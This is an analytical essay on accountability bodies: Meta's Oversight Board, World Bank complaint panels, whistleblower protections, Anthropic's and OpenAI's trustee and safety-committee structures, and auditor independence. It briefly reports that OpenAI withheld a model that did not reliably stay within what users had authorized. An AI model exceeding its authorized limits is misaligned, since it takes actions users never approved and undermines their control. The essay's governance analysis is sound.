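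By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals to Meta's Oversight Board, which had decided 20 cases and overturned Meta in 14. Its output rose to more than 50 decisions in 2023, after it introduced short rulings for cases in which Meta admitted a mistake. But Meta makes so many decisions about posts that rulings on individual posts can correct only a small fraction of its errors.

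The advisory recommendations have therefore probably mattered more than the binding decisions. The Board had made more than 300 by late 2025, and by the Board's count, Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them. That figure includes unfinished work, so the share Meta has fully adopted is lower. One useful result is that Meta now tells users which rule it thinks they have broken.

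### What Meta did not tell the Board about cross-check

Under a program called cross-check, Meta gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before removing them. The program was directly relevant to the Board's best-known case, Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in January 2021, but Meta did not mention it when referring the case. Meta also declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions. When the Board later pressed for an explanation of cross-check, Meta replied that the program affected only a small number of decisions.

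In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents from former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The Board then said that the company had not been "fully forthcoming", and the company conceded that describing cross-check as applying to a small number of decisions could mislead.

A million appeals had not exposed the program. Users knew that Meta had removed their own posts, but had no way to tell that it would have left the same words up for a famous footballer. Only an insider could show that. The Board had asked the right question but had no power to demand the records.

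Meta then asked the Board to review its cross-check program. In December 2022 the Board concluded that the program served Meta's business interests more than the human rights commitments Meta claimed to honor, and that it left harmful posts up for days while they awaited review. The Board made 32 recommendations, and Meta accepted 26 at least in part.

The Board's standing was less secure after January 2025, when Meta ended outside fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Meta made this change, its biggest in policy for years, without first asking the Board for a policy opinion, and the Board's charter did not require it to ask. In April the Board criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure, and called on it to assess their effect on human rights. The Board's decisions on individual posts remained binding.

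### Criticisms and replies

Critics say that both bodies have too narrow a remit. The Panel can find that the Bank broke a policy but cannot recommend remedies, and the Oversight Board has no binding power over the systems that determine which posts people see. The usual reply is that an overseer should not run the institution, and a limited question does allow a careful answer. According to the Task Force, even some managers whom the Panel has investigated regard its reports as highly professional. But comparable development banks let their complaint bodies make recommendations, and there is little sign that these bodies have ended up running the banks.

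Both are also slow. The Oversight Board originally allowed itself 90 days for a case, by which time most people are no longer paying attention to the post. It has since added an expedited procedure, which it first used in December 2023 for two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas. The Panel has more reason to be slow, because it has to establish what happened in remote places and whether the Bank contributed to it. In the Ruaha case, much of the delay came from management and the directors, who together took almost seven months to settle the action plan.

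A more serious criticism is the lack of a remedy. The Bank Information Center's opinion piece *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system* accuses the Group of persistently failing to provide one. Bradlow and Hunter give the example of a coal-fired power plant in India, where the Ombudsman found against the Group's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation, and the corporation ignored the finding. Villagers sued the corporation in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that international organizations like it do not have absolute immunity, but lower courts later dismissed the case. Supporters can point to numerous Panel cases in which management did act, and to policies that the Bank improved for later projects, though those improvements mostly benefit people other than those who complained.

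Finally, these bodies may legitimize the institution more than they protect complainants. The Task Force writes that the World Bank's mechanisms help support its legal immunities, presumably because governments and courts more readily accept that people cannot sue the Bank if they can complain to it. Schäfer also thinks the Panel gives the Bank valuable legitimacy, but he treats this as a reason for the Bank to protect the Panel's independence. He has a point, since a complaint body gives an institution little legitimacy if everyone knows it isn't independent. But this incentive only works if outsiders notice when the body loses its independence, and Meta's users would not have known about cross-check without Haugen.

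### Complaints about AI companies

Complaints could help an auditor of AI companies decide what to investigate, especially when many unconnected people report the same problem. If hundreds of parents describe similar conversations between a chatbot and their children, the auditor has good reason to ask for the developer's internal tests on that subject. An auditor who worked only from a fixed annual plan might not examine the subject for months.

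But victims of an AI system are likely to know even less about who is responsible than people who live near a World Bank project. A company that loses its customer records to an AI agent may not know which developer trained the model. The auditor should therefore be able to open an investigation without a complaint and without permission from the developer's board. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman opened an investigation without a complaint in 2020, over a chain of private schools in Kenya.

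The Panel examines whether the institution followed its own policies. This test would be easy to apply to developers that publish safety frameworks, and would give complainants and auditors something definite to check. But a developer can rewrite its framework, and would have a motive to make it vaguer if each broken promise led to an investigation, so an auditor would also need standards that the developer does not write.

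Some of the Panel's rules for accepting complaints would do harm in AI auditing. An engineer who knows about a concealed test result may be the only person willing to report it, so a rule that requires two complainants would shut her out. She also should not have to go to management first, the way League petitioners had to go to the governments they accused. The auditor should accept reports of near misses too, so that it can act before anyone is harmed.

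### Whistleblower channels for AI company staff

Employees often have the best evidence, but they also have the most to lose by sharing it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose their vested shares unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They said ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal ones. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns later that year.

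California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the authority to investigate.

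Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and inform their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that their report contributed to retaliation against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

The law's main weakness is that its special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who finds an alarming log would have to rely on more general laws, and an outside evaluator working in the building probably would too. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors more broadly. The European Union has its own channel for alerts about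 AI models.

None of these American rules sends the report to an auditor who must follow it up. An attorney general's office may lack the expertise to tell a serious warning from a quarrel between colleagues, and the company makes the first decision about reports sent through an internal channel. An external auditor could check the claim against the company's systems, so staff who write to the auditor should have the same legal protection as those who write to the state.

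Anonymity is harder to protect at an AI company than in a region of Tanzania. The two residents of Ruaha were among thousands of people with similar grievances, but perhaps only five engineers know that a particular safety test failed. If the auditor asks for that test the next day, the company can guess who talked. The auditor could instead request all test results from several teams over six months, as part of a routine review, and find the failed one there. That takes longer and costs more, and it protects the source only if the auditor already makes such broad requests often enough that another one wouldn't stand out.

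## Trustees with power over a company's board at Anthropic and OpenAI

The World Bank's Inspection Panel can find that the Bank broke its own rules, but it has no vote on how the Bank responds. Anthropic and OpenAI have given people with a public purpose more direct power over decisions. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no stock in the company elects most of the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls the business, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model.

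### What a trustee does inside a company

Stockholders normally elect the directors of an American company and can remove or sue them. The directors hire the chief executive. A director who puts the public ahead of profit is therefore accountable to stockholders who may disagree with that choice.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Directors of such a corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the difference from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could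 have weighed that objection against the price.

This legal form protects a director who wants to delay a risky product, but it doesn't make anyone delay it. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted more than this because customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public can't. Anthropic therefore gave some of the stockholders' usual power to trustees who have no financial stake. Unlike the trustees under the League's mandates, who governed directly, Anthropic's trustees don't run the company, but they choose most of the directors who supervise its managers.

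### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a purpose rather than specific beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two and later three, as time passed or the company raised more money. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, the Trust could elect four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

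The Trust's votes come from one special share. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes Anthropic's five classes of stock, based on the company's prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, and generally votes on nothing else |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders control | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
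| A | Public investors and other stockholders | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None in general |

The trustees cannot themselves dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or stop a release. They would have to replace directors, who would then have to instruct or replace him. Directors don't take orders from whoever elected them, so the trustees can choose people with good judgment but can't tell them how to vote. This seems a reasonable way to influence a company over several years, but it is a poor way to stop a release that is only days away.

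Four of the five trustee positions were filled in late October 2026, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined that month.

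Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, and the sitting trustees have chosen new ones since. They must consult the directors and the chief executive and consider their views. Trustees serve one-year terms, hold no equity and are paid only for their time and service, as Anthropic explained when Bernanke joined in July. The other trustees decide on renewal, so management alone cannot drop a trustee it dislikes. But the term is short compared with the five years that a member of the World Bank's Panel serves.

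The rules on later employment look weaker still. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, became a trustee in January 2026, and on August 4 Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Nothing suggests he did his work as a trustee badly. But a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, which is why the World Bank bans its Panel members from ever working for the bank again.

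### What the trustees may know, and who can overrule them

The trustees have a broad right to request information and resources that are reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. The trustees also get advance notice of some board actions that could significantly change the company. These formal powers are much stronger than the Permanent Mandates Commission's, but the usefulness of the right to make requests depends heavily on who decides whether a request is unreasonable.

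Morley and colleagues list three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises over time, on the theory that the stakes will be higher and the design will need fewer corrections.

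If the founders' special share counts for 50.1% in a vote to abolish the Trust, all other stockholders together have 49.9% and can't abolish it against the founders' wishes. The founders would then be the Trust's best protection against outside investors, but also the people best placed to end it. At a hypothetical threshold of 75%, they would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the remaining votes.

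The Trust Agreement allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, to enforce the Trust, but it gives no such right to the public in whose interest the trustees act. If the trustees neglected their duties, members of the public could find that they had no legal right to enforce them, much as the International Court of Justice ruled in 1966 that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right to enforce South Africa's duties to the people of South West Africa under its mandate.

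The Trust's best-documented acts are appointments. Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to its board. The Trust has also chosen its own new trustees. The trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions about AI risks. There is no public sign that they have ever removed a director or forced management to change course. They may never have needed to, they may have persuaded people in private, or they may have failed to notice a problem.

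### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public investors can buy a share of the profits but get very little control, because the Trust elects four directors and the founders' majority fills the other seats.

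Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. It used that exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. So a structure meant to make the board more independent of commercial interests gave a senior executive a formal role in nominations. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

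Financial pressure may matter more than votes. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Those first-year payments average about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay the first year's bills even if it delayed a model. The later bills are far larger, and paying them presumably depends on rapid growth.

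Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He argued that the new money strengthened the company's resolve, and it does make a delay more affordable. But the trustees would need some way to find out whether he was keeping his promise.

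### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the business and had no duty to increase profits for investors. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

OpenAI's directors had clear legal power to fire Altman. But Microsoft, the company's main investor, wanted him back, as did venture capitalists and most of the staff, many of whom held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

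A board can vote to dismiss a chief executive, but it can't make engineers stay or investors keep funding the company. OpenAI's directors made this harder by explaining so little, which left staff with no documented findings to weigh against losing their leader and perhaps their shares. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by OpenAI to review the affair, later found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. A better audit of OpenAI's models might therefore not have changed the result, though an independent record of what Altman had told the board might have.

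During the crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. His answer reassured investors more than it did anyone who wanted trustees to be able to remove a chief executive when necessary. However, the directors whom the Trust elects now form a majority of the board and could dismiss Amodei. They would face the same problem as OpenAI's directors did, because Anthropic's employees also hold stock, and staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of theirs from the first day of trading.

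### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation to raise capital more easily. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through the right to appoint the business's directors. It also held about 26% of the stock at the time. Anthropic's Trust gains nothing when the company's value rises, whereas the OpenAI Foundation gains billions of dollars to spend on charity. A delay for safety reasons could therefore cost the Foundation money too.

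The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the restructuring, obtained formal commitments before it went ahead. The main one is that decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. The agreements also gave a key role to the Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel led by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that the committee can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the business's board, though he may attend all of the business board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety. Altman left the committee in 2024.

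The power to halt a release fits the problem much better than the power to replace directors. But Kolter described the committee's power more modestly, as being able to "request delays" until OpenAI had taken certain precautions. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

A year later, Kolter's committee had an obvious occasion to act. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorized. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but did not make clear whether the committee ordered the delay, agreed to it or had no part in it. If the committee stopped the model, OpenAI missed a good chance to show that its oversight works.

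One clear advantage of the state undertakings over Anthropic's Trust is that public officials outside the company can hold OpenAI to them. However, a governance expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. He was less worried about OpenAI dropping the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the Foundation still had to focus on safety and could veto decisions on it.

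### Criticisms and the companies' replies

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the best-known criticism of the Trust. Stockholders can apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and Anthropic had not published the details that would show how easily they could do so. The post concluded that Anthropic had not demonstrated that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

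Anthropic has replied that the Trust is an experiment and that such structures are rarely right at the first attempt. The override guards against foolish or hostile trustees, a real danger because the trustees choose their own successors. The company also said in 2024 that Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, held no voting shares and so would not count toward the supermajority. This answers the fear of a takeover by big technology companies, but it doesn't give the supermajority threshold, which readers need to judge the rest of the arrangement.

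The listing brought more disclosure, because companies that sell shares to the public must describe their voting arrangements. It also drew the opposite criticism from some people, who think that the founders and the Trust have too much power and that public stockholders have too little say over strategy. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the value of their shares. Both criticisms can be partly right, because ordinary investors may be unable to change the Trust while the founders, with some help, still could.

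The trustees may also know too little about AI. Two of the first five, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had worked on AI safety, and both left within about a year. The current four are experts in global health, national security, economics and physics. None of them made a career in AI safety, though Stubbs has written about the reproducibility of research that uses AI. Anthropic says it wants a range of expertise because AI will also affect the economy and international security. This is sensible, but the trustees then need technical advice, and the easiest people to ask work for Anthropic.

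Kolter is an AI researcher, so OpenAI's committee has less of this problem. But he and his colleagues also depend on management for facts. His right to see what the board sees doesn't help if managers leave a failed test out of the board's papers.

### Do trustees lack evidence, and auditors power?

Trustees have power but may lack evidence. The case for joining them to auditors is that auditors have that evidence and may lack the power to act on it. This is broadly true at both Anthropic and OpenAI, with some qualifications.

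Anthropic's trustees have a legal right to a great deal of information, but they probably lack time and the knowledge of what to ask for, since at least two of the four run other organizations. Meta's Oversight Board asked Meta about its cross-check program and still got a misleading answer. An auditor who had spent months with the company's engineers would know which test results to request and notice if any were missing.

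Even with evidence of a serious fault, trustees might not act, because they might decide that a fight with the founders would do more harm than the fault. As a hypothetical example, suppose that trustees on their own discover 20% of serious faults and act on 60% of those, so the company corrects 12%. If an auditor finds 80% and gets 90% of those findings to the trustees, who still act on 60%, the company corrects about 43%. But if the trustees act on only 15%, it corrects about 11%, slightly less than the original 12%. The proposal therefore depends on the trustees' willingness to use their power.

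An auditor's report could make trustees more willing to act, because once they had received a dated, written finding, they could no longer do nothing and say afterward that they didn't know, as they could with only a suspicion. In a crisis like OpenAI's, they could also show staff and investors what an outsider had found instead of asking for their trust.

### Terms for an auditor who reports to trustees

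*The Filing*, on the blog thesythesis.ai, claims that Anthropic's Trust can already request external review of the company's risk reports, though this would need checking against the company's own documents. METR's evaluators have also worked inside Anthropic, so deep access for outsiders is plausible. A right to request a review would still fall well short of a standing auditor with a duty to report.

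The trustees, not management, should appoint the auditor and decide whether to renew its contract. The company would pay, but into a separate fund under a fixed formula, somewhat as Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust. Otherwise managers could respond to a harsh report by cutting the auditor's budget the next year.

The auditor should have at least the same right to information as the trustees, with direct access to the company's systems, records and staff. If the company refused a request as confidential or too expensive, it would have to tell the trustees in writing within a few days. An outside arbitrator could settle disputes, because the company shouldn't judge its own refusals.

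Timing would need care. For example, if the auditor found ten days before a release that the model the company tested was not the one customers would get, it would send the finding to the trustees and management on the same day. Management would have three days to reply, and the trustees would then have four days to decide. The company could not release the model until they had. At OpenAI, Kolter's committee could do this with its existing power. At Anthropic, the trustees would need a new power to delay a release or a training run for a limited time, since replacing four directors in a week is hardly practical. The board committees that both companies promised in the White House Accord might also receive such findings.

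The trustees should have to answer every serious finding in writing, with reasons, even if they decide to do nothing. The company should publish how many findings there were and how many led to a change, with sensitive details removed. Kolter's silence about his committee's record shows why this matters, because outsiders can't tell whether a committee had no need to act or was afraid to. A listed company would also need rules on when to tell investors, since news that an auditor has stopped a major model could easily move the share price.

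The terms should bar trustees from taking a job at the company for several years after they leave. The terms should also allow the auditor to read the full Trust Agreement and tell the public how stockholders could override the trustees, as the post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested.

If the trustees ignored a serious finding, the auditor would need permission to take it to someone else. OpenAI's auditor could go to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, to whom the company has already made written commitments. Anthropic's Trust agreement has no comparable public enforcer, so either the company would have to name one in the auditor's contract or a law would have to designate one.

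## What happens when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so even an honest and skilled auditor has a reason to please the client. Audits of Facebook and Enron show how this arrangement can fail. An experiment with factories in India measured how often it fails and what changes when someone else assigns and pays the auditor.

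### Facebook's privacy assessor

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about who could see their information. Facebook admitted no violation and paid no fine, but it agreed to run a privacy program and have an outsider assess the program every two years for twenty years. The FTC (2012) called these assessments "privacy audits" in a letter to a member of the public who had asked for a fine.

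Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012), Facebook selected the assessor, and an FTC official had to approve the choice. Facebook had to send the first assessment to the FTC but could keep the later ones on file unless the FTC asked for them. The order required every assessment to certify that the privacy controls were working well enough, but had no provision for an assessor who concluded that they weren't.

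Facebook hired PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, to examine its privacy program. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2015) is addressed to Facebook's management and examines "Management's Assertion" that the program was effective, judged by "Company-specific criteria". Accountants call this an attestation. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) considers this circular, because management asserts that its program is reasonable and the auditor relies on that assertion to certify it. She quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to a high jump over a bar that the company had designed itself. According to another expert she quotes, an assessor might check that a company has a policy on strong passwords, whereas an auditor, being stricter, would try to set a weak one.

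According to EPIC, an American privacy group, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica collected Facebook users' data from 2014 to 2016, eventually covering as many as 87 million people. PwC's next assessment ran from February 2015 to February 2017 and found that the controls were operating "with sufficient effectiveness". Facebook had learned of the problem in late 2015, but MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook’s practices were A-OK* (2018) notes that it is not known whether the company told PwC. The public learned of the favorable finding only after the scandal, when EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy of the assessment through a freedom of information request.

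PwC reached a different view in June 2019, while the FTC was investigating Facebook. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC told the company that it could not complete its latest assessment but would have found the controls ineffective. The timing suggests that PwC judged more strictly once it knew a regulator was looking, though it may simply have had more evidence by then.

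In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook and a stricter order. The assessor now has to gather its own facts, take samples and run tests instead of relying mainly on management's statements. The FTC can remove the assessor as well as approve it. According to the majority statement from the FTC (2019), a new privacy committee of independent directors must meet the assessor both with and without management present, and Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance every quarter and faces civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely. Two of the five commissioners dissented from the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which put the terms into effect.

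The new method seems to have worked better. In 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again and said the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. But Facebook still hires and pays the assessor, so the improvement may have come mostly from better testing and closer supervision. Who paid the assessor cannot fully explain the earlier failure either, because an assessor hired by the FTC could also have missed Cambridge Analytica if it had relied on management's statements.

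### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution in three seasons of the year and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

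Duflo and her colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and randomly selected 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
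3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, and those plants' auditors did not expect the checks.

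| Finding | Plant chooses and pays | Assigned auditor, central pay |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported nearly three-quarters of their particle readings as just under the legal limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it. The repeat checks put only 19% in that range and found 59% above the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously low. The new system greatly reduced this kind of cheating but did not end it.

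Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where someone other than the plant had assigned and paid them. So the result can't be explained by honest firms joining the new system and dishonest ones staying out. The same firms behaved differently when their incentives changed, which suggests that the terms on which AI auditors work matter more than finding auditors of good character.

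About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, and honest reports might have changed nothing without the threat of punishment. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

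### Why the trial cannot show which part worked

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so comparing the two groups shows only the combined effect of the changes. To separate the effects, Duflo and her colleagues would have needed some plants with only randomly assigned auditors, others with only repeat checks, and so on. They had too few plants for that.

They also expected some parts to fail if used alone. If a central pool pays but the plant still picks the auditor, auditors known for leniency still win work. If the regulator assigns the auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor has to skip measurements to make money. If the fee is generous but there are no repeat checks, the plant can still pay the auditor privately.

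Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a recent repeat check on their work. No similar evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or central pay. The Gujarat results therefore wouldn't prove that those two measures would work for AI companies without the checks.

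### Enron and the board that inspects auditors

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in off-the-books partnerships. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had audited Enron for 16 years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen staff later shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had already collapsed.

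Economists had often argued that an audit firm would protect its reputation because it had so many other clients to lose. Andersen had an excellent reputation and thousands of clients, but this did not prevent the failure. Langenbucher argues in *AI Gatekeepers* that reputation restrains specialist AI auditors even less, because new firms have little reputation to lose. She thinks this gives them a rational incentive to issue overly positive certificates.

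Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from management to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. A levy on public companies and brokers funds the board, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, wanted the law to require companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress declined. Gujarat already had such a rule before the experiment, so rotation alone might not have achieved much.

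PCAOB inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the Big Four firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. These rates are high for a profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections, but they don't mean that 39% of companies published false accounts. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, and an auditor can fail to check something that turns out to be correct. There is also no comparison group of auditors hired by someone other than the client, so the figures cannot show how much of the problem comes from clients choosing their own auditors.

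The PCAOB is also politically vulnerable. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, but the provision failed under the Senate's budget rules. The PCAOB's chair left that July. The SEC, which appoints the board's members and approves its budget, installed a new chair and a mostly new board early in 2026, with a smaller budget. Farley and Lansang, and Brundage and colleagues, propose similar oversight for AI auditors. It would need funding and appointments that a hostile government could not easily change, which would be hard for any law to secure.

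### Should AI developers hire their own referees?

Most American bills on independent verification organizations would let developers choose and pay their verifiers. Developers also choose which embedded evaluators to admit. Supporters of private verification think competition will produce better technical standards than a government agency could write. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that verifiers who compete for developers' money have a reason to go easy on them.

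Evidence from Gujarat supports the objection. Auditors there competed hard, which pushed the price of an audit below the cost of measuring pollution. Plant owners who bought false reports got what they wanted, so they had no reason to switch to a stricter auditor, and the people who breathed the air had no part in the sale. Competition between AI verifiers would help only if developers lost something by choosing a lenient one.

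There is a reasonable case for letting developers choose their auditors, because they know which evaluators understand their systems and can keep secrets, and they may show more to auditors they trust. The independence rules that Brundage and colleagues propose would remove some temptations, but at the lower assurance levels the auditor would still need the company to rehire it.

### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

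The essay in AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer would examine a developer before setting the premium and charge more or refuse cover if the safeguards were poor. A careless inspection would cost the insurer its own money when claims came in, whereas an auditor paid by fee usually has no such stake.

LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, uses fire insurance as an example. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors but gets nothing for that, so homeowners tend to spend too little on fire safety. A company that insures the whole street saves money on every house that doesn't burn, so it has reason to press each owner to do more. A 2025 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog suggests that AI developers would have the same incentive if they shared liability for one another's catastrophic failures. They might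 then form a mutual insurance company, as some large American law firms have done, and monitor their rivals' safety.

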